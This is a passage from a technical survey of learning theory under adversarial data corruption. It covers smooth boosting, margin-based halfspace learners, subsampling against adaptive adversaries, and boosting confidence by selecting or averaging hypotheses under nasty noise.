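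This is still far from polynomial time. But the strongest lower bound Diakonikolas and colleagues know of for statistical-query learners, which use estimated averages instead of individual examples, is only quasi-polynomial, roughly n^(log n). Nobody knows whether an efficient learner for conjunctions can tolerate a constant noise rate.

### Boosting without overweighting the corrupted examples

Unlike rerunning a noise-free learner, boosting can use the noise tolerance the learner already has. Weak learners, which are only slightly better than guessing, often tolerate a fair amount of noise.

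Ordinary boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost fail here because they give misclassified examples more weight after each round. Good hypotheses misclassify examples with false labels, so the weight of those examples keeps growing. In experiments, AdaBoost can perform poorly on noisy data, and one suggested cause is that a few noisy examples end up with most of the weight.

Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, illustrates the problem using a weak learner that tolerates 10% noise and a sample of m examples, 1% of which are corrupt. If boosting raises the weight of some examples to 20/m, 20 times the average, corrupted examples can make up 20% of the total weight, and the weak learner's guarantee no longer holds. If no example ever weighs more than 10/m, corrupted examples make up at most 10%, and the guarantee holds in every round.

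Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, enforces such a cap. It takes a parameter κ, the fraction of the sample that the final hypothesis may get wrong, and works as follows:

1. Give every example a raw weight of 1.
2. Divide the raw weights by their sum and run the weak learner on the sample with these weights.
3. For each example, keep a running score of how far the hypotheses so far have beaten a small target margin on it. If the score is negative, the raw weight is 1. Otherwise, the raw weight shrinks exponentially as the score grows.
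4. If the average raw weight is still at least κ, go back to step 2. If not, stop and output a vote of all the hypotheses, in which each counts equally.

No raw weight exceeds 1, and the raw weights sum to at least κm until the algorithm stops, so no example has more than 1/(κm) of the total weight. With κ = 0.1 this cap is 10/m, as in the illustration. When the algorithm stops, the average raw weight is below κ. Every example that the final vote gets wrong has a raw weight of 1, so the vote is wrong on fewer than κm examples.

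The cap makes SmoothBoost slower than AdaBoost. If each weak hypothesis has an error of at most 1/2 − a, SmoothBoost stops within 2/(κa²√(1 − a)) rounds, or about 2,100 when a = κ = 0.1. AdaBoost needs on the order of log(1/κ)/a² rounds, or a few hundred for the same values. AdaBoost's advantage grows as κ shrinks.

The corrupted examples' share of the weight is at most 1/κ times their share of the sample, so a weak learner that tolerates a noise rate of η₀ yields an accurate learner that tolerates a rate of order η₀ε. Servedio sets κ = ε/4 to leave room for generalization error, so for η₀ = ε = 0.1 the tolerable rate is closer to 0.25% than 1%. Blanc and colleagues show that a rate of the same order is tolerable under nasty noise.

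Servedio proves by contradiction that no boosting algorithm can lower the cap on an example's weight by more than a constant factor. If a boosting algorithm never gave an example more than 1/(64κm) of the weight, it could learn a simple class of two concepts to error ε at a malicious noise rate of 2ε. This is impossible because 2ε exceeds the limit of ε/(1 + ε).

Smooth boosting can help only if some weak learner tolerates noise. For general halfspaces, Tiegel's theorem makes this unlikely, because even an error slightly below 1/2 is hard to reach.

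### Halfspaces with a margin

Weak learners do exist for halfspaces whose genuine examples are separated from the boundary by a margin. The margin γ is the smallest distance between a genuine input and the boundary, where inputs are scaled to have length at most 1 and the boundary, for simplicity, passes through the origin. Requiring a margin restricts D, so a learner that relies on it is not fully distribution-free, though D may otherwise have any shape.

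Servedio's weak learner reverses the direction of every input with a negative label and takes the weighted average of all the inputs. It then uses this average as the weights of a halfspace. After the reversal, every genuine example lies at least γ on the positive side of the true boundary, while a corrupted one can lie at most 1 on the negative side. If the corrupted examples have at most γ/4 of the weight, the average is still at least γ/2 on the positive side, since

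(1 − γ/4)γ − γ/4 ≥ γ/2.

That is enough for an advantage of γ/4 over guessing.

SmoothBoost with κ = ε/4 then gives a learner that tolerates a malicious noise rate of εγ/32, or about 0.03% when γ = ε = 0.1. The sample size is of order 1/(γε)², up to logarithmic factors, and does not grow with the number of features. The rerunning method, applied to a noise-free learner that uses the margin, tolerates a rate of only about εγ², so boosting raises the tolerable rate by a factor of about 1/γ, apart from logarithms and constants.

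Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, raised the tolerable noise rate to order εγ√log(1/γ). The added factor, √log(1/γ), is about 2 at γ = 0.01. They also proved that no learner that minimises a convex loss can tolerate more than order εγ. Most practical methods for halfspaces minimise such a loss as a smooth substitute for counting mistakes. A convex loss is larger the further an example lies on the wrong side, so a few extreme outliers can move the solution a long way.

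Stronger assumptions about D allow much higher noise rates. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) notes that learning halfspaces under malicious noise requires additional assumptions, and recent work has mostly assumed both a margin and a restriction on the shape of D. A common restriction is that D is log-concave, meaning the logarithm of its density is concave, as for a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a ball.

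*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) assumes that the inputs form at most 64 equally likely log-concave clusters centred near the origin, and that the margin is at least 16 log(2/ε)/√n. The learner first reduces the weight of outliers until the weighted inputs have limited variance in every direction, then minimises a convex loss with these weights. The adversary's most influential examples are the distant ones, which lose their weight in the first step. This is the first efficient learner to tolerate a constant noise rate, one that does not shrink with ε.

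The limit of ε/(1 + ε) does not apply, because its proof depends on a rare disputed input that Shen's assumptions rule out. Under those assumptions, every cluster has probability at least 1/64, and the genuine inputs within a cluster are close enough together to outweigh a small number of false ones.

Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, extend this to halfspaces that depend on only s of the n features. Their algorithm needs on the order of s² log⁵ n samples, whereas Shen's needs a number proportional to n. They also limit the sum of the absolute weights, which favours halfspaces that use few features.

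The table lists what efficient learners for halfspaces under malicious noise assume about the genuine inputs and the rate they tolerate.

| Assumption about D | Tolerable noise rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | Order ε/n, up to a logarithm | Kearns and Li |
| Margin γ | Order εγ | Servedio |
| Margin γ below 1/7 | Order εγ√log(1/γ) | Long and Servedio |
| Log-concave, centred, equal variance in every direction | Order ε | Earlier work reviewed by Shen |
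| Margin of order log(1/ε)/√n, up to 64 log-concave clusters | 2^−32 | Shen |
| The same, with only s relevant features | 2^−28 | Zeng and Shen |

The constants in the last two rows are tiny. A rate of 2^−32 is one corrupted example in 4.3 billion, far below the earlier learners' εγ unless ε or γ is extremely small. For 10,000 features at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, Shen's theorem requires more than 10^14 examples. Neither paper optimises its constants, and Zeng and Shen estimate that careful work could raise theirs to 2^−9/k² for k clusters, which is 0.2% for a single cluster.

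The required margin is also large. Each cluster has a standard deviation of at most 1/√n in any direction, so at ε = 0.1 the genuine inputs must stay about 48 standard deviations from the boundary. Spam filters rarely have such widely separated data. Someone who suspects contamination also can't confirm the margin from the training sample, because an example near the boundary may be genuine or planted by the adversary.

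## Drawing a larger sample and keeping a random part of it

Most proofs about learning assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption still holds after an oblivious adversary changes the distribution. An adaptive adversary sees the sample first, so each corrupted example can depend on every clean one, and the result may not resemble independent draws from any distribution. A learner proven to withstand oblivious corruption can then fail badly. The standard remedy is to request far more examples than the learner needs and run it on a small random subset.

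### What the adversary gains by looking first

Blanc and Valiant's example of the problem is estimating how many different items a source can produce. Suppose a spammer's software picks each message at random from a stock of templates, and an analyst with 1,000 messages wants to know whether the stock holds 20,000 templates or 20 million. The analyst answers "20,000" if any two messages share a template. There are 499,500 pairs of messages, so the smaller stock produces about 25 matching pairs on average and the larger one about 0.025.

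An oblivious adversary that can delete 5% of the distribution can't defeat this test. Making some templates rarer, or removing them, only makes repeats more common, so a sample of 1,000 messages from the smaller stock has no repeat only about once in 10^11 samples. With the larger stock, the deletions raise the average number of matching pairs from 0.025 to at most 0.026. An adaptive adversary can defeat the test by reading the messages and deleting the 25 or so that repeat an earlier one, which uses only half of its budget of 50. The remaining messages are all different, as they nearly always would be with 20 million templates.

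Learners can fail in the same way even when every label is correct. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, consider an adversary that reads n clean examples and adds further inputs of its choice, all correctly labelled. They test this adversary against the one-inclusion graph learner, which is close to optimal on clean data. To label a new input, this learner lists every way the class can label the training inputs and the new input together. When the training labels allow either label for the new input, the learner follows a rule chosen so that, if each input in turn were the one with the missing label, it would get at most d of them wrong, where d is the VC dimension. On clean data the new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 inputs, so the expected error is at most d/(n + 1).

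That bound still holds if an oblivious adversary adds any number of correctly labelled inputs. It fails against an adaptive adversary, which chooses the added inputs after seeing the training inputs but not the new input, so the new input is no longer interchangeable with the training inputs. Larsen and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 for which n added examples raise the expected error to 1/4, however large n is.

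ERM's expected error stays of order d log(n/d)/n against this adversary, because a concept that fits all the examples also fits the clean ones. But the majority votes that improve on ERM for clean data can lose their advantage. The adversary finds d inputs missing from the clean sample and adds a few copies of an example that leads ERM to choose a concept that is wrong on exactly those inputs. Most of the classifiers in the vote are trained on at least one copy, so the vote is wrong on those inputs too. The first version of this proof uses an ERM routine designed to fail, but a second version needs only a routine that picks at random among the concepts that fit the examples.

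### Keeping a random part

Subsampling turns a learner that needs n examples into one that needs m, where m is much larger:

1. Request m examples.
2. Choose n of them uniformly at random, without replacement.
3. Run the original learner on those n and ignore the rest.

The adversary corrupts the sample before the learner randomly chooses which part to keep. To mislead the learner reliably, a pattern the adversary creates must therefore show up in most random subsets, and a pattern that depends on the exact contents of the whole sample usually does not.

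Suppose the analyst requests 20,000 messages from the stock of 20,000 templates. They contain about 10,000 matching pairs, and the adversary can delete 1,000 messages. Its best strategy is to delete messages from the templates that occur most often, but that still leaves about 7,400 matching pairs. A random 1,000 of the remaining 19,000 messages contains about 21 of these on average, so the test works again. Requesting only 2,000 messages would not have been enough, because they contain only about 97 repeats and the adversary can delete 100 messages, so more often than not it can remove every repeat.

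Subsampling also protects the contrived algorithm that counts heads and checks for a multiple of 100. If the algorithm runs on a random 1,000 out of a million flips, the number of heads varies between subsets with a standard deviation of about 16, so the adversary can't force it to be a multiple of 100.

Randomly discarding examples does not harm a learner that tolerates nasty noise. A random part of a sample with nasty noise is itself a sample with nasty noise at the same rate, as Blanc and colleagues observe in their comparison of nasty and malicious noise.

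Subsampling draws extra examples from the source and then discards most of them. It is unrelated to "sample amplification", the task of producing a larger sample from a small one so that the result still looks like independent draws.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

In 2021, Blanc and colleagues asked whether adaptive adversaries are ever much stronger than oblivious ones, whatever the algorithm and the type of corruption. They conjectured that subsampling always removes any large advantage, with m polynomial in n and in the number of bits that describe an example. They proved parts of this conjecture.

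Statistical-query algorithms don't even need subsampling. It is enough to round each estimated average they use to the nearest multiple of a tolerance τ. An algorithm that asks for k averages can then receive only a limited number of different sequences of answers, about (2/τ)^k, and a sample of order

(k log(1/τ) + log(1/δ))/τ²

makes it unlikely that the adversary can produce a misleading one. For 10 averages with a tolerance of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this is about 500,000 examples before constants. The authors knew of no algorithm with a proof of robustness to adversarial noise that could not take this form.

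For adversaries that only add examples, subsampling works for every algorithm. The proof is a counting argument. The probability that any fixed set of additions fools the subsampled algorithm shrinks exponentially as m, the size of the larger sample, grows. The adversary can choose from a huge number of sets, but a short list of about n²/β inputs, each repeated many times, can stand in for any of them, where β is a small allowance for error. A random n examples will rarely include the same list entry twice, so this substitution barely changes the algorithm's behavior. The number of short lists does not grow with m, so for large enough m it is unlikely that any of them fools the algorithm. Huber contamination, malicious noise and the fully adaptive version of adding examples are therefore all equivalent up to a polynomial increase in sample size.

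The argument does not extend to deletions. There are about 2^m ways to delete half of a sample of m, and the effect of each depends on which examples are in the deleted places, so no short list fixed in advance can represent them. For deletions, Blanc and colleagues showed only that if any method neutralises an adaptive adversary using m examples, then subsampling does so from a sample of order m².

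Blanc and Valiant proved the full conjecture in 2024. Let X be the set of possible examples, including their labels, and suppose it is finite. If a learner with n examples reaches error ε with failure probability δ against an oblivious adversary, then subsampling from

m = O(n⁴ (ln |X|)² / β⁴)

examples reaches the same error against the corresponding adaptive adversary with failure probability at most δ + β. The contamination rate η does not change either. The only losses are in sample size and confidence.

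The theorem covers adversaries that add, delete, replace or relabel examples. If the adversary can change an example to at most b different values, b replaces |X| in the formula. For an adversary that can only reverse labels, b is 2, so the sample size does not depend on the number of bits in each input.

### Why an oblivious adversary could have done the same

The learner uses only the n examples it keeps, so the adaptive adversary gains nothing if an oblivious adversary could have produced nearly the same n examples.

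A direct proof of this fails because a single oblivious corruption cannot always reproduce the adaptive adversary's effect. Suppose the clean examples are fair coin flips and η = 1/2. The adaptive adversary counts the heads and tails and changes whichever is rarer, breaking ties at random, so the sample is all heads or all tails with equal probability. Any two examples that the learner keeps then agree. A single oblivious corruption would have to produce a fair coin to match the equal chance of heads and tails, but independent flips of a fair coin disagree half the time. An oblivious adversary that first chose at random between an always-heads and an always-tails distribution would reproduce the result exactly. A learner that succeeds against every oblivious corruption also succeeds against a random choice among them.

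Blanc and Valiant prove that such a random choice can always imitate the adaptive adversary, up to a total variation distance of β. In the proof only, they pick k of the m corrupted examples at random and split the adversary's behaviour into cases according to the values of those k. In the coin example, k = 1 is enough because one flip determines all the others. They then need to prove two facts about a typical case.

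The n kept examples must be nearly independent of one another. One example can share at most about ln b of information with the rest of the sample, because the clean examples were independent and the adversary has only b options for each. Each revealed example uses up some of this shared information. After k examples are revealed, for some k of order at most n² ln b/β², too little remains for the n kept examples to depend noticeably on one another.

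Each case must also be something that an oblivious adversary could do within its budget. The adaptive adversary always keeps to its budget, but the clean sample may be unusual in a particular case. The k revealed values carry at most about k ln b nats of information about the other clean examples, of which there are nearly m, so knowing the case shifts the distribution of a typical clean example by at most about √(k ln b/m) in total variation distance. For n examples together the shift is at most n times as large, so m of order n²k ln b/β² keeps it below β. Substituting k = n² ln b/β² gives n⁴(ln b)²/β⁴, the sample size in the theorem.

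In the other direction, a subsampled adaptive adversary can imitate any oblivious one when m is at least 25n²/β². The high power of n comes only from the harder direction.

### From an exact budget to a random one

When the adversary can replace examples with anything, the theorem gives a learner for fixed-rate nasty noise, where the adversary's budget is ηm. Under standard nasty noise, the budget is random and exceeds ηm in about half of all samples. Blanc and colleagues show that subsampling also handles this difference.

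Suppose the subsampled learner has failure probability δ against fixed-rate nasty noise. Take any strategy of a standard nasty adversary, and let z be the number of examples it corrupts. A fixed-rate adversary can copy the strategy as follows:

- If z is at most ηm, it makes exactly the same corruptions.
- If z is larger, it makes the first ηm of them, rounded down, and leaves the remaining examples clean.

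The two corrupted samples differ only in the corruptions that the copy leaves out. On average there are at most √m + 1 of these, since the standard deviation of z is √(η(1 − η)m), which is below √m, and rounding adds at most 1. The learner keeps any given example with probability n/m. The chance that it keeps at least one example on which the two samples differ is therefore at most

(n/m)(√m + 1) = n/√m + n/m.

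If the algorithm keeps none of the examples that differ, it runs on the same data in both cases, so its failure probability against standard nasty noise is at most δ + n/√m + n/m.

For n = 1,000 and m = 100 million, the bound on the added failure probability is about 0.1. This figure uses √m, which overestimates the standard deviation. Using the actual standard deviation at η = 0.05 reduces it to about 0.02. Without subsampling, m equals n and the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

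### How much larger the sample must be

Consider a learner that needs 1,000 examples, each with a 100-bit input and a label, and allow an added failure probability of β = 0.1. There are 2^101 possible examples, so ln |X| is about 70 and its square about 4,900. The theorem requires

1,000⁴ × 4,900 / 0.1⁴ ≈ 5 × 10^19

examples, before the unstated constant. Storing them would take about 600 million terabytes. At the same β, a billion examples would cover only a learner that needs two, and a trillion would cover one that needs about twelve.

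In complexity theory this still counts as efficient, because the sample size and running time are polynomial in n and in the length of the input. The theorem therefore shows that a class with an efficient learner against TV noise also has one against nasty noise, at the same error and contamination rate. The number is useless in practice, but Blanc and Valiant still recommend trying subsampling when the right model of corruption is unclear. This is reasonable because subsampling is easy, and because the bound covers the worst algorithm and the worst adversary, so a smaller sample can be enough. In the template example, 20 times as many messages were enough.

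A theorem this general cannot avoid some polynomial increase in sample size. Blanc and Valiant prove this with the repeat-counting task and an adversary that can delete half the data. About √k examples are enough to distinguish a stock of k items from one smaller by a large constant factor when the adversary is oblivious, but any algorithm needs a number proportional to k, up to logarithmic factors, when the adversary is adaptive. For a million items, that is roughly 1,000 examples compared with a million, so m must sometimes be as large as n². They also cite a result by Canonne and colleagues that, in testing whether a Gaussian distribution has mean zero, an adversary that can only add examples raises the required sample from n to about n^(4/3).

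When the adversary can turn an example into anything, subsampling in particular also needs m to grow with the number of bits per example, at least as fast as n ln |X|/(ln n)², up to constants. For the learner above, this lower bound is only about 1,500 examples. Nobody has closed the gap between n² and n⁴.

The theorem also covers infinite domains if b is finite, as it is when the adversary can only delete examples or reverse labels. If the adversary can turn an example into infinitely many different values, the theorem gives no bound, and no general bound is possible. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed a family of distributions that a learner can estimate from finitely many examples when an oblivious adversary adds outliers, but not when an adaptive one does. This limitation is mainly theoretical, because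 a program reads only finitely many bits of each example.

Some tasks can require far fewer samples than the general theorem suggests. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) considers deciding which of two known distributions produced the data, where adaptive and oblivious adversaries require comparable sample sizes after a small adjustment to the contamination rate. ERM needs no subsampling either, because its proof for nasty noise covers an adversary that has seen the sample. Subsampling is most useful for fast learners whose proofs cover only oblivious corruption.

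Subsampling does not help when the goal is the best possible sample size. Larsen and colleagues asked whether any learner can reach an error of order d/n against their adversary, which would improve on ERM by a logarithmic factor, and the question is still open. They considered subsampling but rejected it because the polynomial increase in sample size would far outweigh the logarithmic factor they hope to save.

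High confidence also requires a much larger m. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies m by 10,000, so Blanc and colleagues use subsampling only to reach a moderate β, then raise the confidence by a separate method whose overhead grows only with log(1/δ).

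## Raising the confidence by selecting or averaging hypotheses

A learner that runs on a random part of a larger sample may still fail more often than its users can accept, perhaps once in 100 training runs. On clean data, the standard remedy is to train several times and keep the hypothesis that does best on held-out test data. Under nasty noise this can fail completely, because the adversary sees the test data before corrupting the training data. Averaging the hypotheses works, but takes many more training runs.

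### Train, test and keep the best

Suppose a learner uses 1,000 clean examples and reaches an error of 5% at least half the time. The following procedure cuts its failure probability to one in a million:

1. Draw 21 separate blocks of 1,000 examples and train on each.
2. Draw about 91,000 more examples and count the mistakes each hypothesis makes on them.
3. Output the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes.

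The blocks are independent, so the chance that all 21 runs fail is at most (1/2)^21, or about one in 2 million. The learner fixes the hypotheses before it draws the test examples, so Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent quantities strays far from its mean, applies to each hypothesis. With 91,000 test examples, all 21 measured errors lie within one percentage point of the true ones, except with probability about one in 2 million. The selected hypothesis therefore has an error of at most 7%. Reducing the failure probability to one in a trillion takes fewer than twice as many examples.

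### Selection under malicious noise

Under malicious noise the blocks are no longer independent, since the adversary can base its corruptions in one block on the contents of earlier ones. The learner's guarantee still applies to each run because it covers every malicious strategy, including those that depend on earlier blocks. For instance, the seventh run fails with probability at most 1/2 whatever the first six blocks contained. The probability that all 21 runs fail is therefore still at most (1/2)^21.

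The test data now include corrupted examples, which can favour a bad hypothesis. If the best candidate has error e, it disagrees with at most a share (1 − η)e + η of the test examples, apart from sampling error. A candidate with error e′ disagrees with at least (1 − η)e′. The selected hypothesis therefore satisfies

e′ ≤ e + η/(1 − η),

so at η = 0.05 selection adds up to 5.3 percentage points. In effect, selection is ERM over a shortlist, and the adversary can force nearly all of this added error with the same false labels that mislead ERM.

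The learner must draw the test examples after all the training examples. If it shuffled the whole sample before splitting it, some test examples would have arrived before some training examples, and the adversary could use its knowledge of them when corrupting the later training examples. The rerunning method of Kearns and Li, which tolerates a noise rate of order (log m)/m, draws the test examples last.

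### Expected error and failure probability

The failure of selection under nasty noise is easiest to describe using expected error. A learner has expected error ε under nasty noise if its error is at most ε on average over clean samples and its own random choices, when the adversary corrupts each sample as harmfully as the rules allow.

A learner that reaches error ε with failure probability δ has expected error at most ε + δ, because a failed run has an error of at most 1. Conversely, by Markov's inequality, a learner with expected error εδ exceeds error ε with probability at most δ. For example, an expected error of 5% guarantees only that at most one run in ten has error above 50%.

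A learner with an error of 5% in every run has the same expected error as one that is perfect in 95% of runs and wrong about everything in the rest. On clean data, selection turns the second learner into one that is nearly always perfect.

### A test set that the adversary has read

Blanc and colleagues constructed an erratic learner for which selection does not help at all under nasty noise. In a spam-filter version, the learner trains on 20 blocks of 1,000 messages and tests on another 5,000, for a total sample of 25,000. Uncorrupted mail is spread evenly over 2.5 million messages, 100 times the size of the sample. For every possible set of these messages, the inputs also include a list naming its members, but lists never occur in uncorrupted mail. The class contains only two concepts, "everything is spam" and "everything is legitimate".

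The learner works as follows:

1. Find the majority label in the block. At η = 0.05 this is almost certainly the correct label for all mail.
2. With probability 95%, give every input the majority label.
3. Otherwise, take the first list in the block. Give the majority label to the list and to every message it names, and the opposite label to everything else. If the block contains no list, treat the list as empty.

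In the last case the hypothesis may be wrong about all genuine mail, but that happens in only 5% of runs. The learner's expected error is therefore about 5%, whatever the adversary does.

The adversary reads all 25,000 messages, makes one list naming them all, and replaces about 1,250 examples with correctly labeled copies of that list. Each block of 1,000 then contains about 50 copies, and the chance that a block contains none is negligible.

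About one hypothesis in 20 is now bad, meaning that it labels only the messages on the list correctly and is wrong on at least 99% of genuine mail. But the list includes every message in the test set, so the bad hypotheses make no mistakes there. The good hypotheses make none either, so selection breaks the tie at random. It picks a hypothesis with an error of at least 99% about 5% of the time, as often as if the learner had trained only once. With 2,000 blocks, about 100 hypotheses are bad and the chance is still 5%. A larger test set does not help either, because the construction uses a domain 100 times the size of the sample the learner requests. On clean data, the bad hypotheses would get every test example wrong, and selection would fail only if all 20 were bad, about once in 10^26 runs.

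A small change to the attack makes selection worse than a single run. The adversary uses a tenth of its replacements to add messages that are not on the list, with false labels. Bad hypotheses agree with these labels because they reverse the label of every message off the list, so they score higher on the test than good hypotheses, which label these messages correctly. Selection therefore picks a bad hypothesis whenever there is one, which happens 64% of the time with 20 blocks and more than 99% of the time with 100.

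The original attack does not require choosing which examples to corrupt, since the learner's shuffle scatters the lists at random anyway. An adversary under strong malicious noise, which sees the whole sample but corrupts a random part of it, could carry out the same attack. Selection fails because the adversary sees the test messages before it writes the training examples.

Larsen and colleagues use a similar trick to attack majority votes, where the example their adversary adds also stands for a set of inputs. For a vote of three classifiers, each trained on a third of the data, about six copies of that example are enough for the attack to work.

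### Averaging instead of selecting

Until Blanc and colleagues proved it, nobody had shown that every learner's success probability can be amplified efficiently under nasty noise. Their method does without a test set:

1. Request nk examples, where n is the number the learner needs, and shuffle them at random.
2. Split them into k blocks of n and train on each, which gives hypotheses h₁, …, h_k.
3. Output the randomised hypothesis that, for each new input, picks one of the k at random and uses its label.

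The error of this hypothesis is exactly the average error of the k hypotheses. In the spam example, about 5% of them are bad, so the combined filter mislabels about 5% of mail in nearly every training run. Without averaging, there would be a 5% chance of getting a useless filter. The expected error is the same either way.

The shuffle stops the adversary from concentrating false examples in particular blocks. Suppose a learner tolerates 50 false examples in a block of 1,000 but fails completely with 100. An adversary that knew which examples would go into each block could put 100 false examples into half of the blocks and none into the others, corrupting only 5% of the data but pushing the average error to 50%. After the shuffle, each block receives about 50 false examples, with a standard deviation of about 7, and practically never 100.

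Blanc and colleagues prove that if a learner has expected error ε under nasty noise, then the average error of the k hypotheses is at most ε + ε_add, except with probability δ, for a k of order

ln(1/δ)/ε_add².

The method does not use η or the input distribution, so it works for both distribution-free and fixed-distribution learners.

Averaging helps little when the learner fails often. A learner that reaches an error of 5% only half the time may have an expected error above 50%, and averaging does not lower it. The failure probability must first be reduced to the amount of extra error one is willing to accept.

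### Why the average stays low

The adversary plans its corruptions for all the blocks together, so the k hypotheses are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality does not directly bound their average error. The proof separates what the adversary can influence from what it cannot.

Each block has a clean version, with the examples it would have held if the adversary had changed nothing. These clean blocks are independent, because shuffling independent draws leaves them independent.

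The numbers of corrupted examples in the blocks are also independent of one another. The total number of corruptions W follows Bin(nk, η), and the shuffle makes every arrangement of them equally likely. A particular pattern with w corrupted positions therefore has probability

Pr[W = w] / (number of patterns with w corruptions) = η^w (1 − η)^(nk − w),

which is what separate tosses of the η-coin would give. Each block's count zᵢ is then an independent draw from Bin(n, η).

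However, the clean blocks and the counts may depend on each other. If the adversary always corrupts the Welsh messages, the blocks with the most Welsh mail receive the most corruptions. The adversary may also corrupt more examples in samples that are easier to spoil.

Let V(S, z) be the highest expected error that an adversary can cause by changing at most z examples in a clean block S. A nasty adversary that faces a single block may make z depend on S in any way that preserves z's binomial distribution. The learner's guarantee therefore bounds the average of V(S, z) by ε under every coupling of S and z, meaning every joint distribution in which each keeps its own distribution.

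The coupling lemma carries this limit over to k blocks. It states that the total V(S₁, z₁) + … + V(S_k, z_k) exceeds

εk + √(2k ln(1/δ))

with probability less than δ. The proof assumes the opposite and derives an attack on a single block that is too strong to exist:

1. Suppose the total exceeds this threshold with probability at least δ. Consider only the cases where it does, and pick one of the k blocks at random together with its count. The average of V for this pair exceeds ε + √(2 ln(1/δ)/k).
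2. The picked block has nearly the same distribution as an ordinary clean block. The total variation distance between the two is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)). The same holds for the picked count and an ordinary binomial count.
3. An ordinary block and an ordinary count can therefore be drawn together with the picked pair so that each differs from its counterpart with probability at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)).
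4. V is never above 1, so replacing the picked pair with the ordinary pair lowers its average by at most 2√(ln(1/δ)/(2k)). This equals √(2 ln(1/δ)/k), the whole margin in step 1.
5. The average of V for an ordinary block and count therefore still exceeds ε. The learner's guarantee rules this out.

Step 2 is the surprising one because the cases it considers may be extremely rare, but coin flips show why it holds. Among 1,000 fair flips, 576 or more heads occur about once in a million times. In those cases, a flip picked at random is heads about 58% of the time. Conditioning on this one-in-a-million event therefore changes the probability of heads on a typical flip by only about eight percentage points, and the bound is 8.3 points.

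The general proof takes any function of a block with values between 0 and 1 and mean μ, and asks how far its average over the k blocks can rise above μ in the rare cases. Restricting attention to cases of probability δ multiplies the mean of a positive quantity by at most 1/δ. Applying this to exp(λ(average − μ)), for any λ > 0, limits the rise to

ln(1/δ)/λ + λ/(8k).

With λ = √(8k ln(1/δ)), this is √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)).

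### How many blocks

The lemma limits the errors that the adversary can cause on average over the learner's own random choices. Those choices can also turn out badly, which adds a further √(k ln(2/δ)/2) to the total error. Dividing everything by k gives

ε_add = √(9 ln(2/δ)/(2k)), or k = 4.5 ln(2/δ)/ε_add².

For an added error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, that is about 26,100 blocks.

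| Added error ε_add | δ = 0.01 | δ = 10⁻⁶ | δ = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9,500 | 26,100 | 51,000 |
| 0.02 | 59,600 | 163,000 | 319,000 |
| 0.01 | 238,000 | 653,000 | 1,270,000 |

The number of blocks grows much more slowly as the failure probability shrinks than as the added error does. Lowering the failure probability from 1% to one in a trillion multiplies the number of blocks by about five, while cutting the added error from five percentage points to one multiplies it by 25.

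At the settings of the first row and middle column, a learner that needs 1,000 examples per block would use 26 million in total. This is about nine times the 2,800 or so blocks that independent hypotheses would need, because the proof has to allow for an adversary that coordinates across blocks. A deterministic learner needs about 11,000 blocks, since only the lemma's part of the bound applies. The proof gives no reason to think these constants are the best possible.

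In the subsampling theorem of Blanc and Valiant, lowering the added failure probability from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ multiplies the sample size by 10^16. Averaging achieves the same reduction with a factor of only 653,000 if the user accepts one additional percentage point of error.

### One label for each input

The combined hypothesis is randomized, so it may label the same input differently on different occasions. A majority vote of the k hypotheses, with k odd, removes the randomness and at most doubles the error. If a fraction p(x) of the hypotheses mislabel an input x, the vote is wrong on x only when p(x) > 1/2. The vote's error on x, which is either 0 or 1, is therefore at most 2p(x). Averaged over inputs, the vote's error is at most twice the average error of the hypotheses.

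The vote often does much better than this. In the spam example, only about 5% of the hypotheses are bad, so the vote is right on every message. The vote does worst when the hypotheses make mistakes on the same inputs.

In the exam problem, deterministic hypotheses cannot avoid the factor of two. Suppose the pass mark is either 40 or 41, a score of 40 has a known probability of 10%, and η = 0.05 under nasty noise. A learner that ignores the data and picks one of the two pass marks at random has an expected error of 5%. Averaging many runs gives a randomized hypothesis that passes a score of 40 about half the time and has an error of about 5% in nearly every training run. No deterministic hypothesis can guarantee an error below 10%, so a vote cannot either. Blanc's conversion, which replaces random bits with a fixed function of the input, avoids the doubling when no single input is common.

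The vote also costs more to use. The randomised filter runs one hypothesis per message, but the vote has to run all 26,100.

### When selection is still sound

Selection remains reliable under nasty noise if the learner's possible hypotheses form a small set fixed in advance. The reason is uniform convergence, which also protects ERM. If the clean test examples measure every hypothesis in the set accurately, it does not matter which of them the adversary steers the learner towards. It can still change test examples, which costs up to 2η by the same counting as for ERM. If the best candidate has error e, the selected hypothesis has an error of at most

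e + 2η,

plus sampling error. At η = 0.05, a shortlist whose best member has an error of 5% can therefore yield a hypothesis with an error of 15%.

Blanc and colleagues use selection this way in a learner for strong malicious noise on uniformly distributed inputs. Each concept corresponds to a secret string of d bits. The learner recovers a short list of candidate strings from the corrupted data and then tests them on the same data. Reusing the data is safe because Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each of the 2^d concepts, shows that their errors on the clean sample are all close to their true errors. The learner also discards some examples, so the sample it tests on may differ from the clean one in up to four places for every corruption. The true concept then disagrees with at most about 4ηn test examples, and any concept that does no worse has a true error of at most about 8η.

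Uniform convergence needs a test set that is large compared with the length of a hypothesis. If every hypothesis the learner can output fits in B bits, there are at most 2^B of them, and about

(B ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2t²)

test examples measure all of them to within t. A filter with 100 weights of 32 bits each has B = 3,200, so at t = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶ it needs about 11 million test examples. In the counterexample, a hypothesis can depend on any set of 2.5 million messages and takes 2.5 million bits to write down, against a test set of 5,000. For any one learner, a large enough test set would restore selection. The counterexample escapes this because its domain, and with it the length of a hypothesis, grows with the test set.

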